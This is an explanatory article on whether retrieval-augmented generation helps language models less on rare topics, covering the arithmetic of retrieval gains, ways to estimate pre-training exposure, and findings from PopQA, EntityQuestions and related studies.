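# Does retrieval-augmented generation help language models less on topics that are rare in their pre-training data?

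## What retrieval adds and how to calculate it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search picks a few passages from a large collection for each question, and a language model writes its answer from the question and the passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that is not in its weights, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

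Retrieval also looks useful for subjects that have long been on the web but that few people wrote about. It is less clear whether it helps as much there as on famous subjects, and people who disagree about this often mean different things by "help". Simple arithmetic resolves much of the disagreement.

### From pre-training to an answer with documents

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. In pre-training, a computer has the model repeatedly guess the next word in a text and adjusts the weights slightly after each guess to make the correct word more likely. This text is the pre-training corpus, which for a large model contains trillions of words and word fragments, mostly from the web. The weights stay fixed after training. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone, and its closed-book accuracy is the share of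 questions it answers correctly without being given documents.

Exposure is how often an entity, fact or topic appears in the pre-training corpus, whether counted directly or estimated. It varies widely, and the literature calls rare subjects the tail and well-known subjects the head. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the relevant pre-training documents for thousands of questions. For the question of which city Dante came from, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Closed-book accuracy rose with the count. When they retrained a model without the relevant documents, its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many, so the link is probably causal.

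Arve Furset, a Norwegian composer and jazz musician, is an example of a subject with little exposure in pre-training. "Where was Arve Furset born?" is one of thousands of plain questions that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, for *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. A model without documents can answer it correctly only if it retained information from a page about him, or by a lucky guess.

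Before any question comes in, someone assembles a datastore, the collection of documents that the system will search. Here it is the English Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, the retriever scores the passages against the question and returns the best few. A program then puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model, called the reader, writes the answer. The answer about Furset is in this datastore, because his article opens with his birth in Askvoll, in western Norway. A passage known to contain the answer is called a gold passage, and a reader that receives this one only has to copy a word.

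The search went wrong instead. The retriever that Sciavolino and colleagues tested ranked three other passages highest, all vaguely Nordic and none helpful. They were about Gard Agdi, a son in a legendary Norse genealogy; a queen who named her daughter, Yrsa, after a dog; and a sailor who went by the pseudonym Arvid Noe.

That retriever was DPR, and its mistake is typical of dense retrievers. A dense retriever is a neural network that turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of several hundred numbers) and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. It learns this from pairs of questions and matching passages, and it handles synonyms and paraphrase well. BM25, the older method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. It gives far more weight to words that few passages contain, so "Furset" counts for a great deal and "was" for almost nothing.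 BM25 needs no training, but it gives a low score to a passage that makes the right point in different words. Tang and colleagues report that dense retrieval dominates current systems, that BM25 is often the safer choice for proper names and identifiers, and that many systems run both and merge the rankings because the two methods fail in different cases.

In newer systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The parts are the same, but testing is harder because the model answers some questions without searching. A tester who doesn't log when this happens will attribute answers that came from the model's weights to retrieved documents.

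### Why retrieval might help more on rare subjects, or less

Retrieval may help more on rare subjects because the model has more room to improve there. A model that correctly answers 80% of questions about well-known subjects can gain at most 20 percentage points from documents. If it answers only 15% correctly on rare subjects, it can gain up to 85. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) starts from the idea that models retain facts rarely discussed on the web poorly, and so need outside text for them. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects of very different popularity, to test this.

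The argument holds only where a document can supply the missing information. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) compared factual questions with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found that retrieval helped little on the arithmetic. Those problems already include all the information needed to solve them, and extra text mostly distracts the model.

Retrieval might help less on rare subjects because every part of the system depends on data, and data on rare subjects is scarce everywhere. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same trivia questions in several collections. Ranking the questions by this count gave nearly the same order for Wikipedia, the standard datastore in research, as for the web corpora used for pre-training, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Wikipedia therefore tends to have little material on the same subjects the model knows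 little about. But one passage in the datastore may be enough to supply a fact that appeared too rarely in pre-training for the model to learn.

Then the retriever has to find that passage. Dense retrievers also learn from text, and they represent names they seldom saw in training less precisely. *RPDR* (2026) explains that the names of many rare people differ only in a small part, and a dense retriever that has hardly ever seen the distinctive part relies on the common one, so it matches other people named "John". *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as blind spots, entities that a retriever keeps missing even though the datastore holds a relevant document. BM25 is less exposed to this problem, but Kandpal and colleagues found that its success also depended mildly on the number of relevant documents.

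Some theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2025) represent knowledge as a network in which entities are points and facts are links. Pre-training gives the model some of the links. Answering a question that needs several facts means finding a path between two points, and each search returns one random link from a point the model chooses. They prove that the number of searches needed in a random network depends on a threshold. If the known links connect the points only into small, separate groups, the number grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. Once the known links join a large share of the points into one piece, a constant number of searches is enough on average, however big the network. They also show that knowing many links does not guarantee a short search. If the one missing link is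 the only bridge between two halves of the network, finding it takes a number of searches proportional to the network's size.

That is a reason to expect documents to help most where the model already has plenty of related knowledge. But the argument is limited, because real retrievers do not return random neighbours. The theorem also concerns questions that require combining several facts, whereas a question about Furset's birthplace can be answered from one passage.

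We might expect retrieval to help more on rare topics because closed-book accuracy is low, or to help less, mostly because the search is poor. Both conditions can hold for the same subject, so only measurement can show which has the larger effect.

### The formula

Four quantities are enough. Let *a* be closed-book accuracy. Let *h* be the hit rate, the share of questions for which some retrieved passage contains the answer. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has the usual definition, an average over questions that each count as a hit or a miss; papers also call it recall@k when they look at the top *k* passages. Let *u* be the reader's accuracy on the hits and *m* its accuracy on the misses. Then:

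accuracy with retrieval = *h*·*u* + (1 − *h*)·*m*

gain from retrieval = *h*·*u* + (1 − *h*)·*m* − *a*

This is bookkeeping. Every question is either a hit or a miss, so the equation holds for any system and any set of questions. A slight rearrangement is more instructive:

gain = *h*·(*u* − *m*) − (*a* − *m*)

The left term is the gain from hits. The right term is the loss from reading documents at all, since a reader with useless passages often does worse than the same model with none. When asked who directed *Black*, a question in PopQA, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali from its weights, but it answered "Noel Black" when given a passage about the American director of that name. For *The White Suit*, a Serbian film, GPT-3 named the wrong director on its own and the right one with the passage. Retrieval breaks even when the hit rate equals (*a* − *m*)/(*u* − *m*), and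 below that rate the system would do better without documents.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports enough PopQA results to fill in the formula. GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without the passage, 10% only without it, 17% only with it, and 49% neither way. The paper also gives the hit rate in each of these groups. Together, these figures give *a* = .34, *h* = .42, *u* = .84 and *m* = .10. Accuracy with retrieval is then .42 × .84 + .58 × .10, or 41%, a gain of 7 points.

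In the same table, GPT-3's closed-book accuracy was about 51% on the questions where the search hit and about 22% where it missed, so the search tended to succeed on questions the model could already answer. Adding the retrieved passage raised accuracy to 84% on the hits and lowered it to 10% on the misses. Forecasts that raise *h* in the formula while holding *u* and *m* fixed are unrealistic, because the questions that a better search newly reaches are probably harder.

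The label "contains the answer" can also be wrong, because the usual check is a text match. For the question of who produced *The Faculty*, the reference answer is Robert Rodriguez. The retrieved passage mentions him as director and does not state who produced the film, but a text match counts it as a hit. GPT-3 answered with another name, so the case lowers *u* even though the reader could not have found the answer in the passage.

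*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) separates the questions a model could already answer from those it could not. If *a* is the share it answered correctly without documents, the gain from retrieval is (1 − *a*)·*r* − *a*·*d*, where *r* is the share of wrong answers that documents correct and *d* is the share of right answers that they spoil. For a model with seven billion parameters, documents corrected 8.0% of the 81.5% it had got wrong and spoiled 51.2% of the 18.5% it had got right, for a net loss of about 3 points. Pandey's scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, which lowers all the accuracy figures, but the pattern of gains and losses is clear enough. The formula also shows why retrieval has an advantage on rare topics, because when *a* is close to zero there are almost no right answers to spoil.

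Under the shorter rule in *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a system should search only if the chance of a good retrieval times the chance of a right answer from it exceeds the chance of a right answer from the weights (*h*·*u* > *a* in the notation above). The rule assumes that the reader never answers correctly from wrong passages, so *m* is zero. This is nearly true for rare subjects but can be far off for well-known ones, because a reader may ignore a bad passage and give the answer it would have given without it.

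### Splitting the hit rate

A low hit rate can have two causes that call for different repairs. The hit rate is a product:

*h* = (chance that the datastore holds the answer) × (chance that the search finds it, given that it is there)

Pandey's experiment used a datastore of 500,000 sampled passages, about 2% of the English Wikipedia. On 500 questions about rare PopQA subjects, every retriever had a hit rate of 0%. The most likely reason is that the sample did not contain the relevant passages, in which case a better retriever would not have changed the result.

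*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) counted the two causes separately for a system that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia and Wikidata. Of 1,200 failures, 312 (26.0%) happened because the datastore lacked the entity, and 145 (12.1%) because the search missed an entry that was there. Tuning the retriever would have addressed the smaller of these two problems. In another 98 failures, the system had the right document but gave a wrong answer.

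### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this table are made up to show how the pieces interact, but they are plausible for single-fact questions.

| | Well-known subjects | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy, *a* | 80% | 15% |
| Hit rate, *h* | 85% | 40% |
| Accuracy on hits, *u* | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on misses, *m* | 70% | 8% |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 91% | 41% |
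| Gain from retrieval | 11 points | 26 points |
| Share of errors removed | 56% | 30% |

For the well-known subjects, accuracy with retrieval is .85 × .95 + .15 × .70 ≈ .91. For the rare ones, it is .40 × .90 + .60 × .08 ≈ .41. The rare subjects gain more than twice as many points because closed-book accuracy on them is low, even though the search finds their answers less than half as often.

Retrieval does not have to help more on rare subjects. With the other numbers fixed, the gain on rare subjects is .82 × *h* − .07, where *h* is the hit rate, so each point of hit rate adds about 0.8 points of accuracy. If the hit rate falls from 40% to about 22%, the rare subjects gain 11 points, the same as the well-known ones. Below that they gain less, and below about 9% they lose accuracy. The well-known subjects would need a hit rate of 40% to break even, because a bad passage can reduce the model's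 accuracy much more on them.

How much a better search would help depends on how the 40% comes about. If the datastore holds answers for half of the rare questions and the search finds 80% of those, a perfect search would raise accuracy from 41% to 49%. If the datastore instead holds answers for 80% of the questions and the search finds half of those, a perfect search would raise accuracy from the same 41% to about 74%.

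The least reliable number in the table is the 70% for well-known subjects on a miss. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) examined questions that GPT-5 Mini answered correctly without documents but for which the search had missed some of the evidence. With passages from Wikipedia, only 9.6% of the answers stayed correct, because the model mostly deferred to the incomplete passages or declined to answer. If *m* for well-known subjects were 10% instead of 70%, the gain from retrieval on those subjects would shrink from 11 points to about 2. Retrieval would then show a much larger advantage for rare subjects, even though its results on them would be the same.

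### Three meanings of "helps less"

Retrieval can "help less" on rare subjects in three senses: fewer points gained, a smaller share of errors removed, or lower final accuracy. In the invented example, it helps less in the last two senses but not the first. It adds 26 points on rare subjects and 11 on well-known ones, but it removes only 30% of the errors on rare subjects, against 56% on well-known ones, and final accuracy is 41% against 91%.

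A better search would also affect the three measures differently. Rare subjects already gain more percentage points than well-known ones. To match the well-known subjects on the share of errors removed, they would need a hit rate of about 67%. Their final accuracy would remain lower even with a perfect search, which would raise it only to 90%.

Measurements can diverge in the same way. Cho and Lee built questions from four datastores, with some questions needing up to four facts, and ran GPT-5 Mini on them with and without retrieval. The results with retrieval are averages over nine retrievers. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

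| Datastore | Closed-book accuracy | With retrieval | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.7% | 80.8% | 7.1 | 27% |
| Company filings | 42.3% | 55.9% | 13.5 | 23% |
| US federal law | 26.1% | 45.8% | 19.7 | 27% |
| Patents | 25.0% | 58.4% | 33.4 | 45% |

As in the invented example, retrieval adds nearly twice as many points on the filings as on Wikipedia, but it removes a slightly smaller share of the errors, and final accuracy is 25 points lower than on Wikipedia. On the patents, retrieval adds more points and removes a larger share of the errors than on Wikipedia, but final accuracy is still well below Wikipedia's. Cho and Lee did not count exposure in the pre-training data, so closed-book accuracy is only a stand-in for it here. Apart from exposure, the filings and statutes are also hard to search because they contain many similar passages.

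Some papers, such as *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), measure gain as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieval to quality without it. For the same gain in points, this measure is larger when quality without retrieval is lower. In the invented example, the gain on rare subjects would be more than seven times the gain on well-known ones by this measure, but only a little over twice as large in points.

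All of these measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone allocating a retrieval budget will care about the gain in percentage points, while someone responsible for a system's fairness will probably care more about the final accuracy for each group of users. Researchers who report a single verdict should therefore name the measure they used. Preferably, they should also report each group's accuracy with and without retrieval, so that readers can calculate all the measures.

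## Estimating how often a topic appears in pre-training data

To compare how much retrieval helps on rare and well-known topics, researchers first have to sort the topics by how often they appear in the pre-training data. Outsiders can't count this directly for most commercial models because the companies keep the corpora secret. Researchers therefore use substitutes, which range from a free lookup on Wikipedia to an index that takes up tens of terabytes of disk. These substitutes agree fairly well on which topics are famous, but much less on the order of the rare ones, where researchers need them most.

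### Counts from Wikipedia

The easiest measure to obtain is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia article. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses it for PopQA because finding every mention of an entity in a corpus takes enormous computation or gives noisy counts, and because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's corpus. A system can look up page views before it has an answer, since they depend only on the subject named in the question.

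Page views measure how often people read about a subject, which may differ from how often the subject appears in pre-training data. They also give every question about a person the same score, even though her birthplace is probably mentioned more often than the name of her piano teacher.

For EntityQuestions, the dataset that includes the question about Arve Furset, Sciavolino and colleagues counted the Wikipedia hyperlinks to each subject. This is a closer measure of exposure, because a link appears only where someone wrote about the subject. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article, so the count is roughly the number of articles that mention the subject. The count is still the same for every fact about a subject.

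In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) added the relation, the kind of fact a question asks for. They used the links in the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles to identify the entities in each summary, and looked up which Wikidata facts connect them. They then counted how often each subject occurs in these facts, both overall and with each relation. George H. W. Bush ranks near the 90th percentile for popularity, but the pair "George H. W. Bush, educated at" ranks only near the 42nd. Model accuracy rose steadily with both counts, but not with page views.

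This method is weak because it uses only the summaries. Maekawa and colleagues report that 65% of the questions in PopQA and 62% of those in EntityQuestions never occur in the facts they extracted. All of those questions get a count of zero, so the measure can't rank them against one another.

### Documents that contain both the subject and the answer

A model can learn that Dante came from Florence only from text that connects the two. Kandpal and colleagues therefore counted documents in which both entities appear, in the corpora themselves. Their procedure had five steps:

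1. They ran an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to a database entry, over 2.1 terabytes of text. In "Dante was born in Florence in what is now Italy", it marks Dante Alighieri, Florence and Italy. The job took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. For every entity, they stored the list of documents that mention it.
3. They ran the linker on each test question together with all its accepted answers, which made the linking more accurate. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the accepted answers are Florence, City of Florence and Italy.
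4. They took the most common entity among the answers, here Florence. From the question they took the entity that shares the most documents with Florence, here Dante.
5. They counted the documents that are on both lists.

They dropped a question if the linker found no entity in it or in its answers, or if the final count was zero, since a zero was probably a linking error. That guess is reasonable, but the rule also removes any question whose answer really is missing from the corpus, and anyone testing rare topics would want to keep those questions.

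To check the procedure, they drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, picked one matched document for each at random, and read it. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. For example, one question asks which New York building designed by William Van Alen was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. A page that names him as the architect of the Chrysler Building but leaves out the record would be in the 27%. So a count of 50 means perhaps 17 documents that state the fact. This doesn't affect how questions rank as long as the share is about the same for rare and common pairs, but a single pooled figure can't show whether it is.

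Counting the documents that mention one entity would be much simpler than counting those that mention both, and over all questions the single count does correlate with accuracy. But when Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents, neither entity's own count predicted accuracy. Their explanation is that common entities tend to appear alongside many others, so the single count works only because it usually rises and falls with the pair count. For example, Florence appears in a vast number of documents, but almost none of them help a model answer where a minor poet was born if only three mention the poet.

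The retraining experiment also supports the pair count. Kandpal and colleagues took 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of counts and deleted all their matched documents, about 30% of the C4 corpus. Accuracy fell on questions that lost many documents but changed little on those that lost few, because the model did badly on them either way.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, people who could see the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest related documents in the pre-training data. This is evidence against the idea that questions about rare topics are simply harder.

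Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, reached the same conclusion about the pair count using cleaner data. They trained small models on Wikipedia alone, after marking about 400 million mentions of entities in it, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team". The number of passages containing both subject and answer tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views or the count for either entity alone. This also held for models trained on much broader data.

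### Searching trillions of words directly

Entity linking takes weeks and must be redone for each new corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a search engine that counts how often any string appears in a corpus of trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), usually in under 20 milliseconds. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there.

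For the text "Dante left Florence and Dante missed Florence", the sorted list begins with position 4 ("and Dante missed…"), then position 1 ("Dante left…"), then position 5 ("Dante missed…"). Because all occurrences of "Dante" are now next to each other, the program only has to find the first and the last, and their positions in the list give the count. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

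The index needs 7 bytes per token. Liu and colleagues built one for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine with 128 processor cores. Disk space is the main expense. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, put the index for a corpus of 4 trillion tokens at about 28 terabytes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and covered 46 terabytes, including three crawls of the web from early 2025. Searches of the compressed index are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short string and up to 25 seconds for a very long one. Liu and colleagues and the *Infini-gram mini* team both offer public access to their indexes, so for many purposes a tester can get a count with a web request.

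Liu and colleagues' engine returns the number of times a string occurs, not the number of documents that contain it or the number of times a particular entity is mentioned. It can also search for documents that contain two strings, which gives something close to Kandpal's pair count without an entity linker.

Such a match does not prove that the text states the fact. Min and colleagues, who use these counts to decide when a system should search, examined false sentences that their check had let through. In 59% to 68% of them, depending on the test set, the two entities occurred together in the corpus, but the sentence stated the wrong relation between them.

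### How well page views match the counts

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) uses an index of this kind to check the easiest measure to obtain against direct counts. The index covers the whole 7.4-trillion-token corpus used to train two of the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data. Building it took a week on 16 large machines.

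They drew 5,000 random Wikidata entries for each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products), counted every name in the corpus, and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent of each type. They compared the ranking by count with the ranking by page views. They also had the models judge which of each pair of entities of the same type is more popular, and turned those judgments into a ranking. The table gives the average rank correlation with the direct counts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

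| Entities | Page views | Pairwise judgments by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | .76 | .80 |
| 200 rarest of each type | .10 | .31 |
| 200 most frequent of each type | .41 | .51 |

Mozafari and colleagues interpret the .76 as evidence that exposure and popularity on Wikipedia are correlated, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because they left out the middle of the range. A measure that put every entity in the correct half and ordered each half at random would score .75. So page views separate very rare entities from very common ones about as well as possible, but add little information beyond that. The correlation was practically zero for the rarest people and places. For works of art it was weak even among the most frequent ones (.16), while for the most frequent places it was .70.

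Page views may still be useful for moderately rare subjects. The comparison covered only the rarest 200 entities of each type, the bottom 4% of a random draw from Wikidata. Their counts probably differ little, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. The correlation might be higher among the other 4,600 entities of each type, which weren't compared. Until someone tests them, it is safer to use page views to split subjects into a few broad groups than to make fine distinctions among the rarest.

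### When the corpus is secret

If a developer does not publish a model's pre-training corpus, a tester can count how often a topic appears in a public corpus instead, assuming the two are alike. Kandpal and colleagues' counts suggest that they usually are. Counts from four pre-training corpora had rank correlations of .94 to .97 with one another, even though different groups had assembled the corpora. Their correlations with counts from Wikipedia were lower, at .87 to .91.

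The agreement between corpora may be worse for the rarest subjects, though, because TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents. A rank correlation also ignores how large the counts are. OpenWebText, one of the four corpora, has 39 gigabytes of text and the Pile has 825, so a fact with 40 documents in the Pile may have two in OpenWebText. A threshold such as "fewer than 100 documents" therefore doesn't carry over from one corpus to another, even though the order does. Kandpal and colleagues scaled up the OpenWebText counts to the presumed size of GPT-3's corpus, and warned that the results might be inaccurate.

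The model itself offers a rough cross-check. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scores how familiar a name is to a model as the average log-probability of its tokens:

familiarity = (1/*L*) · Σ log P(token *i* | the tokens before it)

Here *L* is the number of tokens in the name. Across 22 models, this score's rank correlation with page views averaged .70 and ranged from .51 to .85. The pairwise judgments in the table above are another such check, and for the rarest entities they matched exposure better than page views did.

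Neither measure should define the frequency groups in a test of retrieval. Both come from the model being tested, so they reflect how well it learned a topic as well as how often the topic appeared in its training data. The log-probability also depends on the wording of the name, so an obscure band named after an everyday phrase will get a high log-probability.

### From entities to topics

Exposure is a property of entities and facts, but a tester usually has to report on topics, such as Norwegian jazz or tropical diseases. To estimate a topic's exposure, the tester first needs a list of its entities from a source that doesn't favour famous ones. A Wikidata category, a textbook index or a log of users' questions will do. A list written from memory will contain mostly well-known names. It is also better to settle the list before looking at the model's answers.

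In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied 719 medical exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis. They used GPT-4o to extract five findings from each patient's story, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid". With Infini-gram, they counted how often each candidate diagnosis appeared in the corpus of an OLMo model, and how often it appeared within 1,000 tokens of each finding. A simple formula applied to these counts picked the right diagnosis out of five in 46.7% of cases, compared with 44.1% for the OLMo model itself.

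So the counts do contain medical information, but the formula and the model were both right on 24.8% of the questions, barely more than the 20.6% expected if the two were unrelated. This is a reason to use counts to describe groups of questions rather than to predict single answers.

Once every question has a count, preferably a pair count, a useful summary of the topic gives the median, the quartiles and the share of questions below some low threshold, such as ten documents. The share is useful because two topics with the same median can differ a lot in how many of their subjects appear in very few documents. The mean is a bad summary because one very common subject can inflate it. If nine of a topic's ten composers appear in 20 documents each and the tenth appears in a million, the mean is about 100,000 documents, while the median is 20.

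The tester then groups the questions into bins to see how the gain from retrieval changes with exposure. The bins should be logarithmic (1 to 9 documents, 10 to 99, 100 to 999 and so on), because counts span many orders of magnitude and equal-width bins would put almost every subject into the lowest one. Subjects with a count of zero need a separate bin.

Sciavolino and colleagues divided their list differently, into eight groups with about the same total number of links. The top group therefore holds a few very famous entities, and the bottom group holds a great many obscure ones. This works for showing a trend, but it gives little detail about the rare entities.

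Each bin should also have a similar mix of question types. On PopQA, accuracy on questions about a subject's country hardly depended on the subject's popularity, probably because models can often guess the country from the name. If such questions are concentrated in the rare bins, rare topics will look easier than they are. Maekawa and colleagues avoided much of this problem by sampling up to 200 facts per relation, for 32 relations, in each of seven count ranges.

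Finally, each bin needs enough questions to limit sampling error. Kandpal and colleagues left out bins with fewer than 500. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points with 500 questions and ±12 points with 66, the size of the smallest of Min and colleagues' eight bins.

The margin of error on the gain from retrieval depends on how many answers retrieval changes. On PopQA, retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and spoiled 10%, a gain of 7 points. With 500 questions, the margin on that gain would be about ±4.5 points. With 66 questions it would be ±12, so the true gain could easily be zero. Comparing the gains in two bins takes more questions, about 800 in each for a margin of ±5 points on the difference.

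### Errors that put subjects in the wrong bin

Aliases make counts too low, since a search for "New York City" doesn't find "NYC". Gottesman and colleagues found that searching for every known alias made string search worse, because the extra names brought in more wrong matches than right ones. As they examined more passages per entity, the share that concerned the entity fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name alone, and to 27% for a search on all aliases that ignored capitals. For searches over their marked-up mentions, it stayed above 97%.

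However, marking up mentions in 3.6 billion tokens took them five days on eight graphics processors. The corpus that Mozafari and colleagues indexed is about 2,000 times larger, so it would take 28 years at that rate. As a compromise, Mozafari and colleagues kept the aliases but had GPT-4.1 remove the ambiguous ones, such as "us" for the United States.

Ambiguous names make counts too high. "Buffalo", for example, can mean a city, an animal or a football team. An unknown person who shares a name with a celebrity ends up in a bin with famous people, and the model's poor answers about him lower that bin's accuracy. Missed aliases make counts too low and put well-known subjects among the rare ones. Because both errors mix rare and well-known subjects, the measured difference between the two groups probably understates the real one.

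Spelling causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Infini-gram splits text into tokens before indexing it, so Jia and colleagues also had to search for variants with different capitalization and spacing.

Duplicated pages inflate counts too. Infini-gram counts every occurrence, so a product page that a shop repeats a thousand times adds a thousand to the count. Counting documents instead doesn't help if the copies are separate documents. Infini-gram also returns the positions of the matches, so a tester can sample the text around each suspicious name and see how much of it is distinct.

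Copies of the test itself are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the entries they checked in SQuAD, a widely used reading test, also occur in web crawls. If a question about an obscure subject is in the corpus along with its answer, closed-book accuracy will be far higher than the subject's count would suggest. Xu and colleagues' check is easy to reuse. A researcher can cut the question into overlapping 50-character pieces, search for each one, and treat the question as suspect if 80% or more turn up.

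The dates of the data also matter. Page views from this month can be high for a subject that hardly anyone had heard of when the developers collected the corpus. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views at the end of 2024, when their corpus ends, and mention Greenland as a subject whose popularity may have risen sharply since. A public index that is older than the model causes the opposite error, giving a count of zero for a recent event that may appear thousands of times in the model's training data. Subjects that became known after the index was made belong in a separate group, because their zero counts don't measure exposure.

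## Testing factual questions about rare and well-known subjects

Once the questions are in exposure bins, a tester can ask the model each one three times: closed-book, with a gold passage, and with the results of a real search. Comparing the three accuracy figures for each bin shows whether a weak result comes from the model's memory, the search or the reading.

### Three conditions

In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, the model answers 15% of questions about rare subjects correctly closed-book, 41% with a real search, and 90% with gold passages. The search therefore adds 26 of the 75 points that gold passages would add. The other 49 points are lost because the search is poor or the datastore is incomplete. The last 10 points are lost to reader errors or faulty questions, which a better search would not fix.

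Accuracy with the gold passage slightly overstates the best a model can do with real retrieval, because the gold passage usually comes alone, while a real search also returns passages that may distract the model. It is therefore worth recording whether the search found the answer to each question, which gives the hit rate and the model's accuracy on hits and on misses.

The prompt can distort the comparison. When a passage did not contain the answer, the GPT models that Maekawa and colleagues tested often replied that the context did not provide the information. Their scoring counts this as wrong, although the same model might have answered correctly without a passage. Telling the model to answer anyway would probably raise accuracy, but it would also produce more false answers. A tester should use the same policy for all bins, because the choice matters most on well-known subjects, where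 the model can answer correctly without the passage.

*RPDR* examined 50 questions on which its retriever had failed and found that 24% of them were ambiguous. For example, "Who is the creator of Finale?" could refer to an album or a song, but the answer key accepts only Madeon. A gold passage removes the ambiguity by showing which Finale the question means. Part of the gap between results with gold passages and results with real searches is therefore due to ambiguous questions.

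### Closed-book accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues measured closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA with two families of open models. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion parameters (weights). It correctly answered about 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its corpus, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

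The retraining experiment supports a causal reading of this curve, because accuracy fell mainly on questions that lost many documents. Removing so much text made the retrained model slightly worse overall, so Kandpal and colleagues compared it with the original only on questions whose documents they had removed. Both models had 4.8 billion parameters, and a model of that size had learned almost nothing from a handful of documents.

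The same pattern appears on PopQA, which measures popularity by page views instead of document counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* compared ten models on PopQA's 14,000 questions. The strongest, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, scored only 19% on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was roughly .4 for davinci-003 and .1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which makes sense because a small model does poorly on famous subjects too.

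### Accuracy with a gold passage

In the gold-passage condition, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, and it rose most on rare facts. Without the passage, accuracy had increased with the number of relevant pre-training documents, but with it, accuracy decreased as that number rose.

People showed the same trend on these questions. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about rare facts are more often simple, and that rare subjects have shorter articles, which are easier to read. If so, the highest achievable accuracy is greater in the rare bins, and equal accuracy across bins with a real search would mean that the rare bins lose more accuracy to imperfect search.

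Maekawa and colleagues ran the same condition on WiTQA, the test set they built from subject-relation pairs. All ten models improved with the supporting passage, and even the smallest, Flan-T5-small with 60 million parameters, reached 78.1%. Its mistakes were simple. For example, in one passage Susanna Wesley is the daughter of Mary White and the mother of Charles Wesley, but the model answered "Mary White" when asked for Charles Wesley's mother.

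The way the team made the test partly explains these scores. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from the supporting passages, and the team kept a question only if GPT-3.5 could answer it from its passage. Humans rewrote the 5% of questions that still failed after three rounds. Models given the gold passage will probably score lower on questions that users type.

### Accuracy with a real search

Kandpal and colleagues then replaced the gold passage with the top three paragraphs that BM25 found in Wikipedia. These paragraphs improved GPT-Neo's results in every bin, most of all on rare facts.

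The PopQA experiment gave models only the top passage retrieved by either BM25 or Contriever, a dense retriever. With Contriever's passages, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat davinci-003 working without documents on the 4,000 least popular questions. On the most popular subjects, davinci-003 did at least as well without documents as with them.

Retrieval corrected 17% of davinci-003's answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong. The top passage contained the answer for 88% of the questions it corrected, but only 14% of those it made wrong. In both cases, the model mostly followed the passage.

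Maekawa and colleagues found the same on WiTQA. In 82% to 89% of cases, depending on the retriever, GPT-3.5 either answered correctly with a passage that contained the answer or answered incorrectly with one that didn't. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered without documents that George H. W. Bush attended Yale. When BM25 retrieved a passage about his presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M University campus, the model changed its answer to Texas A&M. For Ellen Litman, a novelist much less famous than Bush, the model incorrectly answered Stanford without documents but correctly answered the University of Pittsburgh when given a passage about her.

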